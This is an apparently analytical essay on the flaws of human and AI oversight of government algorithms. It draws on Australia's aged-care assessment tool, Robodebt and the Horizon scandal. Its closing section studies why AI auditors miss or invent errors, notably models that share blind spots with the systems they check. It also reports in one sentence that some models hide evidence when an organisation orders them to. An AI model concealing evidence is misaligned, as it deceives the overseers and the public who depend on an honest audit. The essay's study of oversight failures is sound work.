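In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 policies that relied on people to oversee algorithms and argues that requiring a human check can make matters worse. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, yet the policies make faulty systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism of the algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency can also blame that person, who may have had little real control.

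Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the evidence. This seems right, but it is a reason to test oversight, and the oversight in Allegheny County might well have passed such a test.

Some overrides also do harm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better.

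As AI improves, staff who check its decisions will have fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. Suppose a model decides 10,000 claims and gets 4% wrong. If staff catch half of the 400 errors but wrongly overturn 2% of the 9,600 correct decisions, they fix 200 and spoil 192, a net gain of only eight. If a better model gets only 1% wrong, the same staff fix 50 decisions and spoil 198. The institution would then have a reasonable argument for ending staff's power to override the model. The Australian government ended that power without showing that its algorithm was better than its staff.

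### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Older Australians who want government-funded help at home need an assessment. Since the Support at Home program began on 1 November 2025, an algorithm in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) has set how much funding they get. A separate algorithm rates how urgently they need help.

An assessor visits or phones the person and answers the tool's questions, using up to 11 clinical tests. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a collection of internal papers, the algorithm then takes into account what the person can do, how well their present arrangements meet their needs, and "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities. The assessor can also type notes, but officials told a Senate inquiry that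 the algorithm does not use them, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the algorithm rules-based, so it differs from the AI that earlier sections described. The part that handles compounding factors uses regression equations, which are statistical formulas that an expert can read.

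#### How assessors lost the override

Assessors could override the tool in an early trial in 2022, in which actors played the older people. Officials told the inquiry that the government had decided to remove this power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. But assessors do not seem to have known that. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* pointed out that the department's guidance still allowed overrides in May 2025.

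Just before the launch, the department issued a new manual that limited overrides to residential care and a few short-term programs, such as end-of-life care. Assessors who recommended ongoing help at home had to accept the algorithm's funding level. If anyone asked how the department could be sure the result was right without the assessor's judgment, its prepared answer was that the algorithm was "built on data from over 22,000 assessments".

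The override button stayed in the software for the permitted cases, and anyone who used it had to give a reason. From 1 November the department planned to monitor its use and raise any improper overrides with the assessors' employers as part of contract management. It promised to be "supportive and educational", but it would still be treating an assessor's disagreement with the algorithm as a compliance problem for the employer.

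The legal basis was section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which sets out the criteria for each funding level. The department read it as leaving no room for a different result. Senator Paul Scarr, who sat on the committee that had examined the rules, objected in *Senate Speech* (2026) that section 81-10 does not mention overrides and that nobody had told the committee it would have this effect.

A human official, called a delegate, still formally makes each decision. When Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for, an official replied that the delegate decides "to run the algorithm" and confirms that the answers accurately describe the person. Green's objection applies better to this arrangement than to most of the policies Green reviewed, because the delegate is named as the decision-maker but cannot change the decision.

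#### Complaints

Pocock told a Senate hearing in June 2026 about a man with very poor sight who could find the toilet because he knew his house, but could not see whether things were dirty or which medicines he was taking (Rintoul, *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*). The algorithm put him at level two because he was mobile and continent, but Pocock thought any experienced clinician would have said level four. His daughter moved in and used up her long service leave to look after him. If this account is accurate, nobody had entered a wrong answer, so the assessor had no mistake to correct.

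According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, the department stressed that the algorithm relies on what assessors enter. The independent MP Monique Ryan replied that the input might be right and the output "entirely wrong".

Specialists raised faults that could affect many people. The Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine told ministers in a letter on 1 April 2026 that the tool did not capture frailty well enough and gave too little recognition to poor sight and hearing. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the tool had also repeatedly failed to recognise how urgently people with motor neurone disease, which can progress very fast, needed help. The government gave people with the disease a separate priority pathway on 3 June. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the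 Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed the tool among several features of the program that were "all too often accelerating decline".

Care providers complained too. One in Queensland said that 37% of its requests to raise a client's level had failed, compared with virtually none before November 2025, according to The Weekly SOURCE (2026). Ageing Australia, an industry body, said it had more than 150 examples of wrong results. These figures call for some caution because providers earn more when their clients get more funding. The earlier system might also have been too generous, since it refused almost no upgrades.

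#### The department's defence

The department argued that the old system was unfair because people with similar needs got very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors put 20–25% of people approved for home care packages at the highest level, but in some parts of the country they put up to 60% there. Officials added that people had accumulated A$4 billion in unspent funding, which suggested that some had received more than they needed.

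This is a serious argument. Differences in age and health might explain part of the gap between regions, but probably not all of it, and the bail study shows that human discretion can be worse than a formula. But a formula can also be consistently wrong. If it gives too little weight to blindness, it will systematically underrate blind people.

The department also said that few people objected. A senior official told the June hearing that assessors had completed 212,549 assessments since November and that only 0.5% of people had asked for a review (The Medical Republic, *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*). But people have to ask in writing within 28 days, and many of them are frail or have dementia. People had made 989 requests in about seven months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25, so the monthly rate had risen almost tenfold.

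By early June the department had finalised 606 of these requests. It had upheld the original decision in 92 cases and changed it in 132, and most of the others had been withdrawn or had no legal standing. The decision therefore changed in 59% of the reviews that reached a clear result. That isn't the tool's error rate, because the department reviewed only the decisions people asked it to, but it makes the 0.5% figure much less reassuring.

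The third defence was testing. In 2023 the department tried the tool's questions in 22,002 real assessments. It hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. The consultants examined whether the data was fit for building an algorithm to work alongside human decisions about funding. They did not review the algorithm, and wrote that it was out of scope to say whether the system would be good enough "to remove the role of a human decision-maker". They also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before it affected anyone's funding.

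Nobody outside the department seems to have checked the final algorithm's results before the launch. The department's secretary, Blair Comley, could not confirm in June that independent clinicians had validated the final algorithm. Comley pointed instead to validation at earlier stages and to more than 200,000 assessments during the design phase.

#### Correcting inputs but not results

In June 2026 the government let assessors reopen a completed assessment to fix a genuine mistake. If the corrected answers produced a different funding level, the assessor's manager would choose between the old level and the new one, according to HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026). Assessors still could not change a result that followed from correct answers, so the new rule did not help the man with poor sight.

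The Senate voted to restore the override on 2 July, according to The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). It would let assessors step in if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. A bill also has to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority, and in late October the law still didn't give assessors this power.

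### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose 2017 report had helped the Robodebt scheme to continue, announced an investigation into the aged-care assessment system in April 2026. It was much firmer this time, finding on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026).

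The Ombudsman found that public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers led to a result, and said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. The department had also not complied with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations. One was that people subject to automated decisions should have a plain-language explanation and a way to seek review, and that the rules and algorithms should be public. The other was that a body should monitor and audit automated decisions.

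In an internal email of 19 October 2025 about the first of these recommendations, an official had taken the opposite view, writing that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The official also noted that the published rules left out the regression equations. Both descriptions are fair. An expert with the equations could understand the algorithm, but the department had not published them, so it was effectively opaque to everyone outside the department. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed this, but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results.

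The department again cited its 22,000 trials and the 200,000 later assessments. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The reply is sound, because a small change to a formula can move many people from one funding level to another.

The investigation did not test how often the algorithm's results were clinically wrong, so the tool may be more accurate on average than the assessors were. Neither the department nor its critics have shown which is more accurate. Finding out would require independent clinicians to assess a representative sample of people without seeing the algorithm's results, and then compare their assessments with those results.

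The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision for a result that was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year. In late November a parliamentary committee also recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).

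### Overrides as a record of errors

An override fixes one person's result, and it can also help an institution notice a systemic error because it records what the algorithm produced, what a trained person thought the result should have been, and why. When senators asked how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's results, officials could not tell them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that assessors override 3% of all results, but override 60 results among 200 people with severe sight loss, where the usual rate would give about six. That difference would be too large to explain as 60 assessors each having an unusual case. The department could have had figures like these by Christmas 2025. Instead it had to learn about errors from letters, reviews and senators' anecdotes, which depend on an old person or their family knowing that the result was wrong.

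The department could use high override rates for particular groups to decide where to send independent clinicians. Those rates would not prove that the algorithm was at fault, since assessors might be too generous to people they have met and feel sorry for. Assessors affected by automation bias would also miss some errors, so a low override rate for a group would not show that the algorithm's results for that group were right.

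Someone also has to review the record of corrections to find the fault behind them. Staff corrected nearly all the accounts that Horizon's Dalmellington bug had distorted, but for years those corrections did not lead anyone to the bug.

Letting staff change only the inputs may make records less accurate than letting them change nothing. If an assessor is sure that a woman needs more help but cannot override the result, the assessor has a reason to describe her as a little less steady on her feet than she is. She gets her care, but her file shows no disagreement between the assessor and the algorithm. If the department later uses such files to refine the algorithm, it will be relying on answers that assessors distorted to change the result. There is no evidence of how often this happens, and such evidence would be hard to collect.

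An institution that distrusts its staff's overrides could still record their disagreements with the algorithm. An assessor who disagreed could propose a different result, and a second clinician could decide the case without knowing which result was the algorithm's. That would limit the damage from bad overrides, which is the main worry once a system makes few errors. The second clinician would need the power to change the result, because staff would probably stop registering disagreements if nothing ever came of them.

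The review route planned for January 2027 might produce some of this information if the department counts the cases and looks for patterns. But it will cover only exceptional circumstances, which may exclude common ones such as being old and having poor sight.

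## Could AI-assisted auditing find systemic errors sooner than people did?

AI-assisted auditing, which uses AI to search decisions, complaints, code or records for signs of systemic error, could probably have exposed faults in Horizon years earlier than people did. It would have helped less with Robodebt, because government lawyers had questioned income averaging before the scheme existed. Both claims are guesses, since today's AI didn't exist in 2001 or 2016. An auditor would also have needed records that the institutions were reluctant to share.

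No audit could have found Horizon's faults sooner than the Fujitsu employees who knew before the rollout that it could produce false losses. A fairer comparison is with the people who brought the faults to public attention. Computer Weekly published subpostmasters' stories in May 2009, nearly ten years after the rollout began (Christie, 2022, *The Post Office IT scandal*). Robodebt drew public criticism by the end of 2016, and the first tribunal ruling against averaging followed in March 2017.

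### Looking for odd results

An auditor can start with only the results, in a table that gives each decision's date, amount and, ideally, the office and software version behind it. She uses earlier years or similar offices to work out what normal results look like, and a program lists whatever differs from them. She can use the list to decide where to look, but she still has to find out what went wrong.

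Robodebt suits this method well. The department had not labelled the debts that relied on averaging, so when the Royal Commission wanted to know how many had reached the tribunal, staff had to search the files by hand. Carney explains that they looked for runs of identical fortnightly income. Most people who work while on benefits have earnings that vary. If a file shows exactly A$1,000 in every fortnight for half a year, either the person had an unusually steady job or someone had replaced the real figures with an average. The search took what Carney calls "vast departmental resources".

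If the department had the fortnightly figures in a database, a programmer could have found these runs with a short query listing every debt in which the recorded income was the same to the cent for, say, six fortnights in a row. Ordinary database software has been able to do this for decades. AI adds little at this step, except that an official who can't write a query can now ask for one in plain English.

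AI would have been more useful for the next step. A salaried receptionist may really earn the same amount every fortnight. Telling her apart from a casual labourer whose income the department had averaged requires reading the payslips, bank statements and letters on each file, and a language model can read hundreds of thousands of them. It might also have searched the internal reviews for people who lost at that stage and gave up. Carney says staff could not feasibly do this by hand.

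#### Prosecutions before and after Horizon

The obvious comparison for Horizon, and one journalists have often made, is the number of prosecutions before and after the rollout. Computer Weekly gives an average of six convictions a year between 1991 and the year before Horizon arrived. A table in the Post Office's *POL FOIA response to Mr Nick Wallis* shows 20 convictions in 1998 and 78 in 2001. An AI given only these figures would probably report a sharp rise in convictions.

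The jump mostly disappears in better data. *Fifth Witness Statement of Simon Recaldin* (2024) describes how a law firm combined more than 100 of the Post Office's old spreadsheets, checked them against case files where it could, and picked out the earlier prosecutions that would have relied on Horizon if the branch had had it. The firm dated each case by when the investigation began, since a conviction in 2000 might concern events from before the branch got Horizon.

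| Year investigation began | Comparable prosecutions | Of which about a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 26 | 15 |
| 1997 | 39 | 18 |
| 1998 | 70 | 29 |
| 1999 | 101 | 22 |
| 2000 | 98 | 30 |
| 2001 | 63 | 28 |

All the 1999 prosecutions, and most of those in 2000, concerned conduct before the branch had Horizon. An auditor who made this comparison in 2002 would have seen prosecutions fall and shortfall cases stay near their 1998 level, and might well have concluded that Horizon was working properly.

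Post Office's *Freedom of Information Request* (2024) reports a 90% rise in comparable prosecutions, from 333 in 1990–2000 to 633 in 2000–2009, but warns that this does not necessarily reflect the effect of the rollout. The warning was justified. The records contain only 29 comparable prosecutions for all of 1990 to 1995, probably because most of the paperwork is missing.

The years before Horizon are also a doubtful baseline because some prosecutions then may have relied on faulty software too. From 1992, about a tenth of branches used an accounting program called Capture, which the consultancy Kroll concluded in 2024 could well have created shortfalls.

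Later figures look more suspicious. Shortfall prosecutions averaged 38 a year from 2003 to 2007, then reached 70 in 2008. A program monitoring these numbers would have flagged the increase, but a tougher prosecution policy could have produced the same rise, since the Post Office chose whom to prosecute.

#### Shortfalls would have been better evidence

An auditor would have learned more from the shortfalls themselves. The Post Office installed Horizon gradually, so the auditor could have compared branches that had it with branches that did not. Suppose, with invented figures, that in one month 150 of 5,000 branches with Horizon reported an unexplained shortfall, compared with 100 of 5,000 without it. If Horizon made no difference, the two numbers would typically differ by about 16 through chance. A gap of 50 would be strong evidence that Horizon was causing shortfalls, provided the Post Office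 had not installed it first in the branches most prone to them.

It would not be evidence of a bug, because people make mistakes with unfamiliar software. But those mistakes should become rarer after a few months, while a bug will recur whenever a branch triggers it. The auditor could have checked which happened if she had honest records of shortfalls under both systems, but it is not clear that anyone kept them.

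An odd result is easier to interpret when someone else has an independent record of the same event. During a national outage in May 2016, a Mrs Burke paid a customer £150 and Horizon lost the withdrawal. According to the judge's account, reproduced by Bentham's Gaze, she tracked the customer down at home and went with him to his bank, where a statement confirmed that the money had left his account. A program that matched all of that day's withdrawals against the banks' records could have found every such loss without anyone having to visit customers.

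#### The data-mining project that the Post Office did run

In 2013 the Post Office paid a company called Detica for a six-month analysis of its branch data, to find where it was losing money to fraud and rule-breaking. *Fraud and Non-conformance in the Post Office; Challenges and Recommendations* (Ferrari and Coyle, 2013) compared the cash that 11,235 branches declared each day with the amount shown in Horizon's records. Over 100 days, the two figures matched on ten days or fewer at more than half of the branches, and never matched at about 2,000. The analysts suggested several reasons, including cash machines, trouble balancing the till and invented figures, but did not list a software fault.

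The analysts also trained a model to predict which branches would fail an audit, using about twenty warning signs. It rated 39% of all branches as high risk, and about half of the branches that failed were in that group. Picking 39% of branches at random would have caught about 39% of the failures, so the model was only slightly better than guessing.

A more accurate model could have been worse for subpostmasters. A Horizon bug could make cash seem to be missing from a branch, and the branch could then fail an audit. A model trained on those audits would learn to flag subpostmasters affected by bugs as suspects. Ferrari and Coyle criticised the Post Office's habit of blaming an individual instead of looking for root causes. But the Post Office had asked them which branches to worry about, and a better algorithm would still have been designed to identify those branches.

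#### The NHS plan

The British government announced in June 2025 that AI would scan NHS databases in England for patterns of abuse, serious injury and avoidable death, so that inspectors could visit sooner. The first part, due to start that November, was to flag maternity units with more stillbirths, newborn deaths and brain injuries than expected. The announcement included no figures for how many failing units the system had found or how many false alarms it had raised.

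Searching data for systemic errors has worked without AI. Statistics on death rates helped expose terrible care at Stafford Hospital from 2007. The hospital's managers at first blamed the way it had recorded its data.

### Grouping complaints and rulings by cause

Complaints can reveal a fault that nobody has thought to look for. An auditor collects the full text of complaints, appeals and tribunal rulings, with their dates. From each one, a language model extracts what happened, which system was involved and what the person or the tribunal thought had gone wrong. It then groups the cases that seem to have the same cause, even if people described it in different words. For example, one subpostmaster might write that a cash delivery had "doubled" and another that the system had "booked it in twice". The auditor gets a list of possible causes, with the number of cases for each, how fast that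 number is growing and a few examples to read.

The Australian department needed something like this. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews there, had never read the tribunal's 2017 ruling that the department could not legally enforce these debts. She told the Royal Commission that the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and that a branch of 400 people could not read them all. That is about 33 decisions a year for each person, on top of their other work. A language model could now sort all 13,000 in a day. It could also have searched the department's files and found the 2014 legal advice on averaging. Bundy had not read that advice either, because she assumed that others had resolved the matter.

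However, rulings arrive late. A tribunal source quoted in a press report, which the AI Incident Database reposted, expected Robodebt cases to take at least six to eight months to reach the tribunal. At full speed, Robodebt raised 20,000 debts a week, which would amount to about half a million in six months. Complaints arrive much sooner, and the department and the Ombudsman were already receiving many of them by January 2017. The Ombudsman opened an investigation that month, so an AI reading those complaints would have found the problem only weeks earlier.

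Another weakness is that an agency can settle a case before the tribunal rules on it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four Australian agencies in 2024 and found that they were particularly poor at learning from settled cases. It recommended that every agency report the themes and trends in tribunal outcomes, including settlements, to its senior executives each quarter. A language model could draft that report cheaply, but if the agency gave the model only published rulings, the report would miss any fault that appeared only in settled cases.

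Complaints also miss errors that the people affected don't know about. One Horizon bug removed a discrepancy from the branch's screen but left it in the central accounts. The subpostmasters' computer expert at the trial also found that the Post Office had suspended investigations into known bugs because subpostmasters had not reported shortfalls (Coyne, 2019, *Supplemental Expert Report of Jason Coyne*).

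#### How well it works in practice

The British government has tested this kind of sorting on responses to public consultations. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in 2025 that a tool called Consult had grouped more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Complaints may be harder to sort, because consultation responses answer set questions, while a complaint may be a long story in which the important detail is a date or an error message.

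Regulators have more experience with complaints. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received more than three million in 2024 and has long used software to look for trends in their text. Most complaints concern credit reports, so a new fault in one small lender's software could easily get lost among them. No regulator or ombudsman seems to have published how many faulty systems it has found by grouping complaints with AI, which would be more useful to know than the number of documents processed.

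An older and encouraging example comes from American disability benefits. Around 2010, the Social Security Administration's Appeals Council began recording, in a standard form, why it sent judges' decisions back. *A Government Success Story* (2015), by Gerald Ray and Jeffrey Lubbers, describes how the agency used these records to identify recurring mistakes and train its judges.

The agency later built a tool called Insight, which reads decisions and flags about 30 kinds of possible error. *Government by Algorithm* (2020), by David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues, discusses it. Insight can flag, for example, a citation to a regulation that does not exist, or a finding that a claimant can do a job that needs more strength than the same ruling says she has. Staff used Insight in their daily work, which many newer projects have not achieved. It was designed to catch mistakes in single decisions,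 but repeated flags of the same kind in one office may be a sign of a systemic error.

### Reading code and fault records

An auditor with access to the supplier's internal records has two more sources, the program's code and the engineers' notes on faults. She also needs to know when each version of the software went live. The audit produces a list of suspected faults, each with a cause and the branches or people it affected.

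On 27 September 2018 the Post Office disclosed 218,367 of Fujitsu's fault tickets. Coyne's first report was due on 16 October, and by then he had reviewed 1,262 of them. At ten minutes a ticket, reading them all would have taken him about 20 working years. He searched by keyword instead, which would miss any ticket where the engineers had used different words.

The tickets were also disorganized and inconsistent. Engineers copied a ticket when another team or branch became involved, and they had no simple way to collect all the tickets about one bug. Even a "master" ticket might omit some affected branches. Engineers attributed the same broad problem to different causes, blaming the user in one ticket and something outside the program in another. They closed some tickets without finding a cause, while acknowledging that something was clearly wrong.

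A current language model could read all 218,367 tickets within those 19 days. For each ticket it could record the branch, the date, the amount, what the user had been doing and what the engineer concluded. It could then merge duplicates and group tickets that described the same behaviour. Coyne would still have had to check the results, but he would have reviewed a few hundred groups instead of sampling half a per cent of the tickets.

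In our imaginary history, Fujitsu could have done this itself much earlier. Its engineers had already diagnosed many of the bugs one at a time, so the biggest gain would have come from combining their tickets with the Post Office's records, which held the other half of the data. A program could have listed every subpostmaster whom the Post Office was pursuing for a loss at a branch where Fujitsu had recorded a fault at about the same time. This list would have been very hard to explain away, and preparing it each month would have cost almost nothing.

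An AI can also search code for faults that nobody has reported. The strongest evidence comes from computer security. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, along with 18 real ones. In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla then reported in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that a newer Anthropic model had found 271. Mozilla fixed these flaws in a browser that millions of people already use.

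An attack that crashes a program makes a security flaw obvious, but Horizon kept running normally while its accounting bugs recorded false losses. To find those bugs, an AI would have needed a rule to test against. Bookkeeping has good ones, such as the rule that the cash leaving one branch must equal the cash arriving at another. An AI with a test copy of Horizon would probably have caught the Dalmellington bug by trying thousands of unusual sequences of actions, including letting the terminal time out halfway through logging on, and checking after each one whether the two amounts matched.

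An AI auditor, like a human one, can't recover information that was never recorded. Some Fujitsu staff had powerful accounts that let them change branch data. Bentham's Gaze notes that between 2009 and 2015, the logs for these accounts showed when someone logged on and off but not what they did in between. If a subpostmaster claimed that somebody had altered her branch data on a particular afternoon, an AI could at most have identified who was logged on at the time.

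### Comparing the code with the law

Software can work exactly as specified and still break the law. An auditor looking for such a fault needs the program, or a detailed specification of it, and the legislation in force when it ran. A language model lists the conditions the law sets and separately describes what the program does. Wherever the two differ, it invents a claimant who would get one result under the law and another from the program. A lawyer then decides whether each example is a real fault.

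This comparison would very likely have caught Robodebt's averaging before the first letter went out, since an obvious test case is a casual worker who earned all her money in half the year. But officials would already have had the lawyers' advice of 2014, which they left out of a Cabinet proposal, and they could have left out the AI's warning too.

Such a tool would have been more valuable to outsiders, but they lacked the information needed to use it. Carney notes that the government kept the details of how Robodebt worked secret. A welfare charity in 2016 would therefore have had the law but not the system's specification.

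A public description of a system may not be enough either. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) worked with eight people from a Dutch city's staff, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices to study a program that applies welfare law to help caseworkers decide who is eligible. The city's public register lists the program's data sources and the articles of law it applies, but the participants identified dangers, including wrongful refusals, that the register alone would not have revealed. The group was small and the study didn't test an AI auditor, but the result suggests an AI given only the register would have missed those dangers too.

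Automatically comparing code with legislation may help most when the law changes and nobody rereads the old code. Carney mentions the jobseeker penalty system that Deloitte reviewed, parts of which had been unlawful since April 2022. The tribunal did not detect this. The Ombudsman later found that officials had wrongly cancelled the payments of 964 people. An agency could run the comparison every time Parliament amended an act, and in this case it might have found the problem about two years sooner.

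Comparing software with the law it implements can reveal real errors. *Catala* (2021), by Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko, describes a programming language they designed for legal rules. When they wrote out the French law on family benefits in it, they found a bug in the government's official software. Lawyers and programmers did this work together by hand, which is slow and expensive. A language model could do much of the tedious part.

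The best-known government use of AI on legislation involved a simpler task. In 2025 Stanford University's RegLab, which develops AI tools for public bodies, helped San Francisco's city attorney search a municipal code of about 16 million words for every rule that requires a city department to write a report. The search found about 500, and the city attorney proposed to abolish or merge more than a third. This is good evidence that AI can find the relevant law in a very large body of text, and that officials will act on the findings when doing so reduces their work. It doesn't show that AI can tell whether a benefits program obeys that law.

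### False alarms

Like the fraud detector described earlier, a program that looks for faulty decisions will produce mostly false flags if faults are rare. In an invented example, an agency makes a million decisions, of which 0.5% are faulty. Its detector catches 90% of the faulty decisions and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | Decisions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Sound | 995,000 | 49,750 |
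| Total | 1,000,000 | 54,250 |

Only about 8% of the flags point to real faults. If each one takes an official 20 minutes to check, the whole list will take about 18,000 hours, or a year's work for ten people. They will see about 11 false alarms for every real fault, and some of them will stop reading carefully by the second week. The detector is still useful, because an official who picked decisions at random would find only one fault in every 200 checks.

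Systemic errors are easier to find than isolated ones because one fault tends to affect decisions that share a software version, office or rule. An auditor can look for these clusters by counting the flags in each group before anyone reads them.

Suppose the agency has 100 offices that each make 10,000 decisions. For simplicity, suppose every decision is sound except for 100 at one office, which missed a software update. A normal office will have about 500 flags, all false, though the number will usually vary by about 20 by chance. The faulty office will have about 585, of which 90 are real and 495 false. That is nearly four standard deviations above normal, and a sound office would have that many by chance only about once in 20,000 times.

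Officials can then start with that office. About 15% of the flags there mark decisions that are actually faulty, and those decisions look alike. After a reviewer has seen five or six with the same strange error, she can stop using the detector and search for that error directly, which will also find the ten faulty decisions that the detector missed.

The auditor has to group the decisions in the right way. If every office uses the same unlawful formula, as with Robodebt, each will have the same excess of flags and none will stand out. She would have to compare debts that relied on averaging with debts that relied on payslips. An AI can try thousands of groupings, such as by rule, version, month or type of claimant. But if it tries 20,000, on average about one will look as bad as the faulty office purely by chance, so she should check any suspicious group against new cases before she accuses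 anyone. False flags can also cluster, for example at an office with a bad scanner.

*Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) lists 29 problems in Horizon and the years in which each occurred. Nine concerned the new version, Horizon Online, and dated from 2010, the year it came into use. An auditor who counted problems by software version would have had good reason to look closely at Horizon Online that summer.

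One of those nine was the bug that hid discrepancies from the branch. Most incidents happened between August and October 2010. Coyne estimated in *Second joint statement of Jason Coyne and Dr Robert Worden*, written with Worden, the Post Office's expert, that the bug had affected about 60 branch accounts. Those branches were about half a per cent of the network and were scattered across the country, so they would not have made any one region look unusual. But the bug appeared when a branch cancelled the end-of-period accounts and then moved on to the next period without logging out. An auditor who grouped branches by what they had done just before their figures stopped agreeing would have put all 60 in the same group.

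## When do AI auditors miss, invent or hide errors?

An AI auditor is especially likely to miss a fault when it runs on a model similar to the one it is checking. Adding more AI auditors has limited benefit because different models tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Some models will also hide evidence if the organisation using them orders them to, although others consistently refuse.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

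Suppose an agency's AI auditor misses 10% of faults, so the agency adds a second one that also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, the second will miss 10% of the faults that got past the first, so together they will miss 1%. If they always miss the same faults, together they will still miss 10%.

Real models have partly correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. A correlation of 0 means their errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. If two auditors each miss 10% of faults, the share that both miss is 1% plus 9% times the correlation. At a correlation of 0.39, both would miss about 45 out of 1,000 faults, compared with 10 if their errors were unrelated.

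The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. If their mistakes had been independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli calculates that the nine votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

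In about half of these shared mistakes, the models saw a contradiction where most people saw none. AI auditors could invent errors this way, and nine reports of the same imaginary contradiction would look very convincing. Kohli's test probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, though, because it treated whatever most of 100 people chose as the right answer, and people disagreed about many of the pairs.

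Models can also make the same specific mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. On another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. So if two AI auditors blame the same line of code for a shortfall, the second auditor's agreement may add little evidence that the line is at fault.

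AI auditors are more likely to miss errors when they resemble the model they are auditing. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models marked the answers of 39 models without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. If an agency's claims tool misreads a certain kind of payslip and wrongly refuses a claim, an auditor built on a related model may well misread the payslip too and approve the refusal.

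#### Do better models help?

Both Kim and Goel found that more capable models' mistakes are more alike. But these models also make fewer mistakes, so they aren't necessarily worse auditors. For example, if two older auditors each miss 10% of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.2, both will miss 2.8% of faults. If two newer auditors each miss 4%, with a correlation of 0.6, both will miss about 2.5%. The newer pair does slightly better, but its second auditor catches only another 1.5% of faults, compared with 7.2% in the older pair.

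The problem seems to persist. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers. On one set of maths problems, every model failed on the same 5.2%, about twice the share Chen expected from how often pairs of models failed together. That estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems.

How much a second developer's model adds seems to depend on the task. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine recent models on formal mathematics, and in most pairs the stronger model solved at least 95% of the problems the weaker one solved. But *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested programming in unfamiliar code, and the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differed by 40 points or more on 14 of about 100 tasks. The second result is mildly encouraging because reading unfamiliar code is closer to what an auditor of Horizon would have had to do.

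An agency with several AI auditors also shouldn't rely on a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. An agency could therefore send a case to a person whenever any auditor flags it, though this would produce more false alarms.

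### Getting the same answer twice

AI auditors can also give inconsistent answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

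The researchers built the test from questions that some model had got wrong, so typical office tasks might produce fewer failures. But 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images, and a benefits agency's files are full of scanned forms and photographed payslips.

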